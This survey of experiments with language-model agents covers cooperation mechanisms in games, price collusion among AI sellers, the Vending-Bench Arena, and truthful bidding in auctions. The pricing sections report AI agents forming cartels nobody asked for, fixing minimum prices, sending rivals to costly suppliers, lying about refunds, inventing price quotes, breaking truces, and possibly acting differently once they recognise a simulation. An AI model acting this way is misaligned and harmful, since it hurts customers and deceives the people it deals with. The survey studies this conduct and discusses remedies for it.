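- **Trust game:** An investor decides whether to put more money into a partner's business, while the partner decides whether to share the returns. If both cooperate, each earns 10. If the partner keeps everything, it earns 20 and the investor 0. If neither cooperates, each earns 4. Only the partner has a dominant strategy, which is to keep the money, but an investor who foresees this will not invest.

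CoopEval tested agents running on six models, counting Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning as two. The other four were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and a small Qwen3 model.

The researchers prompted each agent to maximise its own total points and gave the actions neutral names such as A0 and A1. Agents could randomise by giving each action a probability. Every model played every other model and copies of itself, three times in each combination of positions. The results cover more than 50,000 decisions. To compare games, the researchers rescaled the payoffs so that 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

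### Defection in a single round

Without a mechanism, the agents achieved 7% of the possible gain from cooperation. The newer models almost always defected, in most cases 100% of the time. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six models, cooperated about half the time, but only about 20% in the public goods game.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in nine models playing the prisoner's dilemma. GPT-4o again sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected, while the eight newer models, including Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, defected essentially every time.

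Earlier public goods experiments had linked defection to reasoning, but in CoopEval, Qwen and the version of Gemini without reasoning defected too. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all new models on text produced by reasoning models. Defecting is also the correct response to the prompt, since it earns more points in a single round.

### Repetition and reputation

Under repetition, agents play the same partner again and can respond to what it did. Suppose there is a chance δ of another round after each one, and the partner plays grim trigger, defecting for good after the first defection. An agent that defects now earns 3 instead of 2, a gain of 1. In every later round it earns 1 instead of 2, a loss of 1. The expected number of later rounds is

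δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ ÷ (1 − δ).

Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting if δ ÷ (1 − δ) is at least 1, which means δ is at least 1/2.

CoopEval used an 80% chance of continuing after each round, which gives five rounds on average. Cooperating throughout earns 5 × 2 = 10, and defecting from the start earns 3 + 4 × 1 = 7. The agents could see only the last three rounds, but this is enough to deter defection. A defector gains 1 and then loses 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 on average from punishment over just the next three rounds.

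Under the reputation mechanism, each agent meets a new partner every round and sees that partner's record, much as a buyer checks a seller's reviews. Defecting can therefore hurt an agent even if it never meets its victim again. The simpler version of the record covers the partner's last three rounds, and the fuller version adds the records of the partner's past opponents, their opponents, and so on.

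In theory, the extra information helps agents tell cheating from punishment. If B defected against a known cheat, later partners should not hold the defection against B. With only the simpler record, they may not know that B's opponent was a cheat.

### Mediators and contracts

A mediator is a third party that plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it, much as a navigation app chooses routes for drivers. Its plan is public and depends on how many players delegate. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can then cooperate, defect or delegate. A good mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate and defects for a lone delegator.

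| | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Delegate** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Delegating never earns less than defecting, and it earns 2 instead of 1 if the other player also delegates. A mediator that cooperated for a lone delegator would fail, because the other player could defect and earn 3.

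A contract changes the payoffs themselves by requiring payments between the players, like the 2-point payment for defection described earlier. A smaller payment of 1.5 points from a lone defector to the cooperator gives these payoffs:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Defect** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now earns 0.5 more whatever the other player does, so it is the dominant strategy. Any payment above 1 makes cooperation dominant. Contracts in CoopEval used whole numbers, so the smallest such payment was 2. A contract took effect only if every player signed it.

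### What the theory guarantees

Some games have an outcome that every player prefers to a Nash equilibrium, as mutual cooperation is preferable to mutual defection. Tewolde and colleagues prove that in any such game, mediation or contracts let selfish players achieve the better outcome's payoffs in equilibrium. Repetition and the fuller version of reputation also do this, provided that another round is likely enough. The equilibrium is subgame perfect, which means that players would still want to carry out their threats if they had to.

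The simpler version of reputation has a weaker guarantee. Cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium, but it may depend on threats that players would rather not carry out, because punishing a cheat damages the punisher's own record. The guarantee for repetition and fuller reputation weakens in the same way when agents see only a limited history, as they did in the experiments.

The theorem shows that cooperation is possible under each mechanism, but it does not rule out bad equilibria. If everyone else always defects, never delegates and refuses to sign contracts, a player gains nothing by acting differently. The experiments test whether agents reach cooperation.

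### Results in a mixed population

The table shows how much of the possible gain the agents achieved when all six models were equally common. The figures for individual games are rescaled from the average payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues report.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveller's dilemma | Public goods | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 6% | 3% | 9% | 7% |
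| Fuller reputation | 36% | 2% | 10% | 43% | 23% |
| Simpler reputation | 41% | 4% | 17% | 67% | 32% |
| Repetition | 77% | 36% | 33% | 89% | 59% |
| Mediation | 83% | 67% | 47% | 81% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 71% | 88% | 78% | 80% |

Contracts did best on average, but largely because of their results in the public goods game. In the trust game, repetition did better than contracts or mediation. Repetition was weaker with three players, probably because an agent that stops contributing to punish a free-rider also hurts the third player.

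In a stag hunt, which the researchers ran as a check and left out of the averages, the mechanisms ranked in almost the reverse order. Agents averaged 3.7 of a possible 5 points without a mechanism, 4.3 with contracts, 4.7 with mediation, 4.8 with repetition and at least 4.9 with either version of reputation. Hunting a stag is already the best choice for an agent that expects its partner to do the same, so the agent needs reassurance about its partner more than a payment. GPT-4o and Qwen averaged only 3.5 with contracts, and the researchers suspect that contracts are too complicated for weaker models.

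The models also did not benefit equally. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point that everyone gets if nobody contributes, while Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. Claude's results varied widely between the three repetitions, so a few lopsided contracts probably account for its loss. Overall, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest average payoff and the highest deviation rating, a measure that does not reward agents for exploiting weak opponents.

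When agents explained their choices, they most often cited their own payoff, including when they cooperated. These explanations may not reveal why a model acted as it did, but they fit the idea that the mechanisms gave agents a selfish reason to cooperate.

### After selection

To model users switching to agents that earn more, Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of all six models and ran 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics. They left out the reputation mechanism because agents constantly change partners under it, which does not fit a metagame.

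| Mechanism | Equal shares | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated. With a mechanism, agents that failed to reciprocate, delegate or sign earned less and became rare, but they did not improve. GPT-4o would still have achieved only 25% of the possible gain against the final population under mediation.

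An agent's early success could also depend on partners that later disappeared. In one public goods example with contracts, Qwen fell from second-best model to second-worst by the end.

The figures near 100% apply only to selection among these six models, not to a new agent, such as one trained to write misleading contracts or to defect just before an interaction ends. Tewolde and colleagues leave tests with such agents to future work.

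### Why reputation did badly

Reputation has about as much theoretical support as repetition. In the most comparable human experiment that Tewolde and colleagues cite, participants gave more under indirect reciprocity than under direct reciprocity. The language models did the opposite. Three features of the results are puzzling.

**More information seemed to reduce cooperation.** Agents with the fuller record cooperated less on average than agents with the simpler one. But about two thirds of that gap comes from the trust game, and there was no consistent difference in the prisoner's dilemma. The next table gives results for that game under five settings.

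| Chance of another round | Rounds visible | Repetition | Simpler reputation | Fuller reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3 | 86% | 54% | 47% |
| 80% | 3 | 77% | 41% | 36% |
| 90% | 3 | 84% | 32% | 41% |
| 80% | 2 | 85% | 49% | 54% |
| 80% | 4 | 85% | 42% | 41% |

The fuller record did better in two of the five settings. Both versions did better with two visible rounds than with three or four, which suggests that agents handle long records badly.

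Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *The Memory Curse* that a longer history can reduce cooperation. They had copies of the same model play each other for up to 500 rounds. In 18 of 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as agents saw more past rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it could see two past rounds and 21% when it could see 80.

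When the researchers replaced the history with an invented cooperative one of the same length, cooperation largely recovered, so the content of the record mattered more than its length. A long record includes old defections, and agents may keep responding to them. This applies less directly to CoopEval's windows of two to four rounds, but the fuller reputation record can contain many more games.

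**Agents under the simpler version of the reputation mechanism did worse as the chance of another round rose**, even though a higher chance should make a good reputation more valuable. The scoring may explain part of this. The researchers ran a fixed number of rounds and weighted each by the probability that play would have reached it. The first round counts for about 30% of the score when the chance is 70%, but only about 10% when it is 90%. If cooperation starts high and then declines, a higher chance lowers the score even if the agents behave identically.

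**Agents cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record.** They did punish defection, defecting 80–100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. Records are empty only in the first round, so this also compares the first round with later ones. An agent that has met several defectors may become wary of everyone, even partners with good records. The agents' explanations are consistent with this, as 58% of those given under the reputation mechanism mentioned uncertainty about other players.

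Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, gives a broader explanation that he calls strategic legibility. A contract states how it changes the payoffs, and with a mediator the agent only has to decide whether to delegate. With a reputation record, the agent must work out what past behaviour means and how to respond. CoopEval also gave agents no way to agree on what counts as good conduct, so Tewolde cautions that the results apply to these versions of the mechanisms and not to reputation in general.

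An experiment with gossip supports this caution. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested self-interested agents in a donation game, in which one agent can give up some of its own payoff to give another a larger benefit. No pair met twice. After each meeting, the recipient posted a public message judging the donor in one of five tones, from approving to harsh. With gossip, cooperation rates ranged from 60% to 100% across models. Without it, six of the eight models never cooperated, and the highest rate was 36%.

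Replacing the gossip messages with a bare 0 or 1 sharply reduced cooperation when agents had no agreed meaning for the numbers. Even with an agreed meaning, several models did worse than with gossip. Verbal judgements apparently helped agents settle on a shared standard. Cooperation generally rose with the weight on future payoffs, as theory predicts. The comparison with CoopEval is loose because these agents valued the next round at 99% of the current one, while CoopEval used an 80% chance of continuing.

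### How agents chose mediators and contracts

Agents in CoopEval had to design the mediators and contracts themselves:

1. Each agent proposes one mediator or contract.
2. Each agent reads all the proposals and approves as many as it likes.
3. The proposal with the most approvals wins, and a random draw breaks ties.
4. Agents decide whether to delegate to the winning mediator or sign the winning contract. A contract that someone refuses to sign has no effect.
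5. The agents play the game.

In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80–89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate and cooperate. The rate was about 22% lower in the other two games, largely because GPT-4o, Qwen and GPT-5.2 made poor proposals.

In the public goods game, 94% of contracts ensured that an agent could never gain by defecting, as did 81% in the prisoner's dilemma. In the trust game, which was harder, 83% of Claude's contracts did so, compared with 50–67% of the other models'. This may be because the trust game requires a larger payment. A partner that keeps all the returns gains 10 points, so a payment of 2, which is enough in the prisoner's dilemma, would not deter it.

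A group needs only one good proposal if its members recognise it. In most games, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70–90% of the time, and all players then signed the winning contract even more often. With mediation, GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was the best choice but randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable". This helps explain why contracts beat mediation in the mixed population but not after selection had made those models rare.

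### Cooperation through similarity

Kundu and colleagues tested a further mechanism, which tells agents how similar they are. Suppose an agent believes its partner will respond to cooperation by cooperating with probability b and defecting otherwise. The agent then expects to earn 2b on average by cooperating. If it defects, it expects its partner to defect too, so it expects to earn 1. Cooperating is better if b is above 1/2. This reasoning treats the agent's choice as evidence about its partner's, which some decision theorists reject.

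In the prisoner's dilemma, six of the nine models always defected when the researchers reported 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. These models reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level.

Kundu and colleagues then measured how similar five of the models actually were, either by comparing their answers to test questions or by having one model assess another's answers. With these scores, the agents achieved 2% to 80% of the possible gain, depending on the questions and the method. The best versions would rank alongside contracts in CoopEval, although the two studies used different models.

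Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated more at higher similarity scores even when the score supposedly came from comparing random dice rolls or coin tosses. A dishonest agent could exploit this by advertising a false score.

### Enforcement and larger games

Three repetitions are too few to conclude much about any single pairing of models, as Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge. The large gaps between mechanisms are more reliable because they draw on many pairings, but the smaller gaps are less certain. For example, repetition in the prisoner's dilemma scored 77% under the main settings but 84–86% under the four alternatives, and the higher scores would put it level with mediation and contracts.

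Enforcement in CoopEval was also perfect, since the program collected every payment and mediators always did what they had announced. Payments worked because points keep their value when they pass from one player to another, which is not true of everything people care about. Repetition is the least demanding of the three strongest mechanisms because it needs neither a trusted third party nor a way to collect payments.

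*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested contracts in a richer game. Two agents cross a board of red and blue squares, using up a chip of the matching colour for each step. Each starts with chips of mostly one colour, so they often need each other's help. They can promise to supply chips for each other's later steps, but without a contract these promises aren't binding, and the agents broke 32% of them on average.

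When agents negotiated a contract that a program then enforced, their joint score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. The form of the contract mattered. The next table covers boards on which neither agent could finish alone.

| Contract | Both agents finished |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| Plain language, with a model as judge | 46% |
| Computer code | 79% |

The plain-language contracts covered about as many steps as the coded ones, but agents with either kind usually needed a few more trades to finish. Agents with plain-language contracts proposed about half as many of these trades and often refused them, saying they already had a contract. An incomplete agreement can therefore be worse than none if agents rely on it too much. The six models were mostly old, so newer agents might avoid this mistake. The models also played only copies of themselves, usually once per board.

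Contracts also benefited the two sides unequally. On boards where only one agent needed help, coded contracts raised the weaker agent's score by 68% and left the stronger agent's about the same, so a selfish agent in the stronger position would have had little reason to sign.

CoopEval's scores count only the players' payoffs, so a contract that fixed prices at customers' expense would score as well as one that protected a shared resource. Tewolde proposes that designers publish a "mechanism card" for each mechanism, listing what it requires, what it guarantees and which safety failures tests have found.

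## Price collusion among AI sellers

When the players are sellers, cooperation can mean keeping prices high at their customers' expense. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) name Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace among the companies that recently adopted generative AI for pricing.

### When a high price can last

Suppose several sellers offer the same product, which costs each of them $1 per unit, and every customer buys from the cheapest seller. If they all charge $2, any one of them can take the whole market by charging $1.99. The others then have the same reason to go lower, and the undercutting stops only when the price reaches cost. Economists call this Bertrand competition. All sellers charging $1 is a Nash equilibrium because a seller that raises its price loses its customers and one that lowers it loses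 money.

Repetition can keep the price up. Say that n sellers together earn a profit of Π per round at the high price, and that after any cut they all charge cost for good. Let δ be the weight that a seller puts on the next round's profit compared with this round's. A seller that keeps its price earns

(Π/n) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = Π ÷ [n(1 − δ)].

A seller that undercuts the others earns almost Π once and nothing afterwards. Keeping the price is at least as good if n(1 − δ) is at most 1, which means

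δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

| Sellers | Share of profit at the high price | Minimum weight on future profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 5 | 1/5 | 4/5 |
| 8 | 1/8 | 7/8 |

Π cancels out, so the condition is the same whether the price is slightly or far above cost. Collusion is harder with more sellers because each has a smaller share of the market and so gains more by undercutting the others. It is also harder when sellers react slowly. If an undercutter can keep the whole market for two rounds before the others respond, three sellers need a weight of about 0.82 instead of 2/3.

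In explicit collusion, the sellers talk and agree on a price. In tacit collusion, they make no agreement, but each keeps its price high because it expects the others to retaliate if it cuts. The condition above applies to both. Talking mainly helps sellers settle on the same high price.

### Two sellers that cannot talk

In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that Q-learning programs can learn to collude tacitly. Those programs need long and costly training, and competitors can easily exploit them, so many doubted that companies would use them. Fish and colleagues tested whether language models would keep prices high without such training.

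Two agents set prices for 300 periods in a market like Calvano's. The products differed somewhat, so the more expensive seller kept some customers and the competitive price was above cost. With a cost of 1, the competitive price was 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both sellers would have charged 1.92. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits, along with notes it had written to itself. The researchers did not give the agents the demand formula or tell them that the rival was a program. The agents could not exchange messages.

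Under the demand formula, an agent whose rival charges 1.92 does best by undercutting to about 1.66, which earns it 41 in that period instead of the 34 it would earn by also charging 1.92. If the rival then charged the competitive price permanently, undercutting would be worthwhile only for a seller with a discount factor below about 0.39.

The main experiments used GPT-4, the only one of five models that reliably found the best price when it had no competitors. Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, neither of which mentioned collusion. Both made long-run profit the top priority. The first added that the agent should not undermine profitability. The second encouraged the agent to try risky or aggressive prices and noted that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales.

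Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level in 21 runs each. The first prompt led to higher prices than the second, sometimes above 1.92, and to profits close to a monopolist's. The table gives averages over the last 50 periods for the second prompt and two later tests.

| Sellers | Price | Profit per seller |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive level | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4, second prompt | 1.69 | 28.6 |
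| GPT-4, second prompt with a preference for early profit | 1.69 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.2, first prompt | 1.79 | 27.2 |
| Monopoly level | 1.92 | 33.8 |

The GPT-5.2 test, from February 2026, shows that the tendency persists in a much more capable model. In a follow-up paper, Fish and colleagues also found it, to varying degrees, in Claude and Gemini models.

When one agent had the first prompt and the other had the second, both still priced above the competitive level, but the agent with the second prompt charged less and earned more. Owners who copied whichever prompt earned more would therefore switch to the second, which would lower prices, but not to the competitive level.

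### Did fear of price wars keep prices up?

The agents' notes contained 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, and 221 of them were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it choose a price again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly levels. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by 0.038. Both changes also erased the agent's other notes, but that cannot explain why the effects went in opposite directions.

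Aversion to price wars was therefore one cause of the high prices, though the measured effect is small. The true effect may be larger, because agents already inclined to avoid a price war would react less to a sentence telling them to avoid one.

The evidence that agents punished price cuts is weaker. With the first prompt, an agent whose rival lowered its price by 0.10 lowered its own by about 0.01 in the next period, and by about 0.02 in the long run if the rival's price stayed low. By the demand formula, a seller that permanently cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66 would earn about 39 per period after such a response, up from 34. The observed price changes were mostly small, and a large cut might have provoked a stronger response. If not, the agents were avoiding a price war that would not have happened.

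### Patience and the number of sellers

Fish and colleagues tried to lower prices by telling agents that early profit is always better than later profit. The instruction made no difference to prices, and the agents mentioned price wars more often in their notes. However, a seller can prefer early profit and still put a weight of 0.99 on the next period's profit, so in theory such a vague instruction need not end collusion.

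*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) gave agents a specific weight to place on future profits. Prices rose steadily with that weight, from competitive levels among impatient agents to high levels among patient ones. The patient agents' prices were 22% higher with two sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. The decline from three to five sellers fits the theory that collusion is harder with more sellers, but the rise from two to three does not.

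Collusion is also possible when the products are identical and the cheapest seller takes every customer. Standard learning programs usually end up at the competitive price in such markets, but *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) found that agents like those of Fish and colleagues kept prices high, though only in some of the set-ups tested.

### Anthropic's pricing game

Anthropic placed three to eight Claude agents in a Bertrand game where all paid the same wholesale price of 10, and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they quickly began to collude. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would cover which part of the market. By round 3, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Choosing a common minimum was probably easier because they knew they all had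 the same costs.

Anthropic then removed all direct communication, but the agents could still see each other's prices on a public listings board, and matched them to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion, but competing sellers of identical goods also end up with identical prices. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had reported how far the matched prices were above 10.

The AI sellers agreed on a minimum price by round 3, which is clearly explicit collusion, and nobody had asked them to do it. Anthropic's agents defected in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, possibly because a bare payoff table does not bring to mind the warnings against price wars common in human writing about business.

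### Vending-Bench Arena

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business tasks, built a simulated market called Vending-Bench Arena. The agents each run a vending machine at the same location and try to earn as much as possible. They find suppliers, negotiate by email, manage stock and set prices. They can also message each other, trade, and report one another for unfair behaviour. Customers almost always choose the cheapest option.

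Vending-Bench instructs agents to do whatever it takes to maximise their bank balance. The results therefore show how a model behaves under strong pressure to make money, and it may behave better with milder instructions.

In February 2026, Futurism described how Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in a simulation that raised the price of bottled water to $3. The model also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and, months later in the simulation, denied having done so. The table also covers later models, drawing on Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

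| Claude model | Price-fixing | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview | Yes | Yes, including lies about paying refunds |
| Opus 4.8 | Yes, but less often | None found |
| Fable 5 | Yes | Yes, including a lie to a supplier about a rival's lower price |
| Opus 5 | Yes | Yes, including invented price quotes |

Opus 4.8 accepted one proposal to fix prices after reasoning that the simulation allowed it, then raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It often threatened a price war against agents that did not keep to the agreed price. In another case, it refused to collude because doing so was "probably against the rules". Andon Labs contrasts this with the older Sonnet 4.5, which refused on ethical grounds. Opus 4.8 often recognised that it was in a simulation, so it could behave differently in a real market.

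In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, Anthropic attributes some of the earlier misconduct to Opus 4.7's training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents, which it says inadvertently contributed to "misaligned behavior including dishonesty". Anthropic removed that training for Opus 4.8, which was honest in Vending-Bench but fell for more scams and negotiated worse. In the single-seller version, Opus 4.8 started with $500 and finished with $2,992 at the highest reasoning setting, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7.

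This explanation fits the change in deception better than it fits the price-fixing. Anthropic's account does not mention cartels, and Opus 4.8, which did not have the training in question, still joined them. The two models may also differ in other ways. Deception returned in Fable 5, which was also the only model to initiate price collusion when it competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

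General alignment tests may not reveal price collusion. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 calls it the company's most aligned model so far on an automated behavioural audit. But TechRepublic reports that in the Arena, Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, and later proposed minimum prices and a division of products between sellers.

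Agents also cheated each other. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, describes a run in which Opus 5 and Kimi K3 competed with GPT-5.6 Sol. All three bought drinks at $1.50, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol charged $2.14. If every customer buys the cheapest drink, keeping the agreement earns each seller a third of $0.65 per customer, or about $0.22, while undercutting the others earns a seller $0.64. Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3.

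When a seller breaks a price-fixing agreement, the other sellers are harmed but customers benefit. Training agents to keep their promises could therefore make them better at colluding, unless the training also teaches them which promises not to make.

### Competitive and erratic play

Collusion is far from universal. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, studied agents running on Gemini Pro in a Cournot game, where each player chooses a quantity and everyone's profit per unit falls as the total rises. If two players each value a unit at 1 and the price equals the total quantity, each chooses 1/3 in equilibrium and earns 1/9. Both would earn 1/8 if they each chose 1/4, but either could then gain by raising its own quantity.

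When the prompt told agents to consider only the current round, they moved to the Nash equilibrium. When they knew the number of rounds, they explored cautiously and changed their quantities slowly, so the outcome depended on their first choices. When they had no information about the number of rounds, their play became unstable.

Yao and colleagues emphasise cooperation in their conclusions, but their cooperative prompt practically explained how to collude. In a related game, agents bid for shares of a resource worth 2 in total. If two agents both bid 0.5, each earns 0.5, and if both bid 0.1, each earns 0.9. The prompt told agents that everyone gains if all bids fall by the same factor, and advised them to signal with a low bid, match low bids and punish high ones. The agents did end up bidding low, but this is better evidence that they can follow such a strategy than that they would think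 of it themselves.

Yao and colleagues also point to earlier experiments in which agents' choices looked closer to random than strategic. By contrast, *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which agents selling several goods divided the market between them without communicating. Researchers who look only for a common high price could miss this kind of collusion.

### Remedies

Banning private communication between AI sellers is the simplest remedy for price collusion, but not a sufficient one. The agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment colluded without ever having a private channel, and Anthropic's agents matched prices after losing theirs. A ban could also make enforcement harder, because messages are evidence of an agreement.

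Hiding each seller's individual choices may work better. In Yao and colleagues' games with more than two agents, the agents approached the best joint outcome if they could see what each of the others did, but not if they saw only the total. Sellers in a shop or marketplace cannot hide their prices, however, because customers need to see them, and a rival's agent can see them too.

Mixing different pricing programs can also disrupt collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, when a language model was paired with a Q-learning program, prices stayed near the competitive level for 1,000 periods, apparently because the Q-learner could not interpret the other agent's attempts to cooperate. Mixing different language models probably disrupts collusion less. Agents with different prompts still kept prices high in Fish and colleagues' tests, and models from three companies agreed on a minimum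 price in the Arena, although Sol broke the agreement at once.

Changing the agents' instructions has had mixed results. Mentioning the benefits of undercutting lowered prices but left them above the competitive level, and stating a vague preference for early profit had no effect. Clear instructions to be impatient or to consider only the current round produced competitive play. But the sellers would have to give these instructions, and they profit from the high prices.

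None of these experiments tested whether audits deter collusion. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) compares prices with the competitive and monopoly levels, which researchers can calculate because they wrote the demand formula. A regulator would have to estimate costs and demand, and might mistake a high competitive price for collusion. An auditor with access to the agent could instead replay its past decisions with one change, such as a price cut by a rival, and record how the agent responds. Fish and colleagues replaced agents' notes in their experiments, which shows that such replays are technically possible.

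### The legal difficulty

American law forbids agreements to fix prices, but a seller that independently charges a high price generally does nothing illegal. Prosecutors could use the messages left by cartels like those in the Arena, but tacit collusion between agents leaves only prices as evidence, and the sellers may not know that it is happening. A seller that asks its model about collusion may get false reassurance. In October 2024, Fish and colleagues got a response from GPT-4 that it would not help a seller collude, although agents built on an earlier version had already kept prices high in their experiments.

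Not knowing that their AI agents collude may not protect companies for long. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, an official at the US Department of Justice, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." They also warn that prosecutions could backfire, because future models will learn from the published cases how sellers collude.

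## Auctions, matching and disclosure rules with AI participants

The operator of a market can choose how participants bid, how the market matches them and what each side learns. Economists have proved that honesty is a participant's best strategy under some of these rules, but people often misreport even then. Language models often misreport less than people do, though how much less depends on the rule, the model and the wording of the prompt.

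### The second-price auction

In a sealed-bid second-price auction, each bidder submits one private bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose three bidders value an item at 90, 65 and 40. If all three bid their values, the first bidder pays 65 and gains 25.

The first bidder could not earn more with a different bid, because any bid above 65 wins at the same price and any bid below 65 gives up the gain of 25. The second bidder could win only by bidding more than 90, and would then pay 90 for something worth 65 to it. Whatever the others do, a bidder's own bid affects only whether it wins, and the other bids set the price, so bidding the true value is a dominant strategy.

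Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, writes the general condition for such a rule in roughly this form:

u(F(θ, r), θ) ≥ u(F(θ′, r), θ).

Here θ is the participant's true preference, θ′ is any other report it could make, and r is what the others report. F turns the reports into an outcome, and u is the participant's payoff from that outcome.

William Vickrey described the second-price auction in 1961, and by 1973 Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves had extended the idea to other decisions, such as public projects. In a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, each participant pays for the loss its presence causes the others. In the example, the second bidder would have won an item it values at 65 if the first had stayed away, so the first pays 65.

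### Do language models bid their true values?

In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran a single-item VCG auction with three bidders 30 times for each of two small Llama models. The bidder with the highest value always won. It bid its exact value of 90 in every run with Llama 4 Scout, but in only one run with Llama 3.1 8B. Its bids with Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 75 to 100.

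These errors did not change who won, because no rival's value was close enough. Against a rival with a value of 80, a bid of 75 would have missed a profitable purchase, and against a rival with a value of 95, a bid of 100 would have won at a loss of 5. An operator who checked only whether the right bidder won would have seen no difference between the two models. The evidence is thin because it covers only two small models from one developer.

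*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared the bids of five models with those of people in published experiments. GPT-5-mini, the only reasoning model, bid almost exactly its value. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a small Llama model mostly bid too little in second-price auctions, whereas people mostly bid too much.

A likely reason for the low bids is that models confuse the second-price rule with the more familiar first-price rule. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) analysed 14,073 short plans that agents from four older model families wrote before bidding. The most common plan was to bid just below the item's value to keep a profit margin. That makes sense in a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, but in a second-price auction it only risks losing the item.

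### Obviously safe choices

Some rules make it easier to see that honesty is safe. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if, whenever a participant could depart from honest play, the worst result of staying honest is at least as good as the best result of departing.

The sealed-bid auction fails this test because, as *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) explains, an honest bid can lose and earn nothing, while an inflated bid might win at a low price and earn something. To see that honesty is better, a bidder has to compare the two bids against each possible set of rival bids.

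An ascending clock auction is obviously strategy-proof. The price rises step by step, and each bidder decides whether to stay in or leave for good. Leaving earns zero. While the price is below a bidder's value, staying can't earn less than that, because the bidder can still leave later. Once the price reaches the bidder's value, staying can earn at most zero.

Zhu and colleagues tested both formats with values between $0 and $49. The table shows how far bids were from true values on average.

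| Model | Sealed bid | Ascending clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

Every model did better with the clock, but the obviousness of the safe choice may not be the only reason. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) discusses a treatment in which people submitted a sealed bid and then watched a clock determine the result. Their choices were no more obviously safe than in an ordinary sealed-bid auction, yet the display removed about half of the gap in errors between the sealed-bid auction and a clock auction in which bidders see rivals leave. Shah and colleagues found a similar effect in two of three models when they merely described a sealed-bid auction as a clock.

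Changing the prompt is easier than changing the auction. Zhu and colleagues kept the sealed-bid format and added different kinds of text to the prompt. The next table gives the average size of the bidding error, whether bids were too high or too low.

| Added text | Error without it | Error with it |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if the bid wins or loses | $3.20 | $1.29 |
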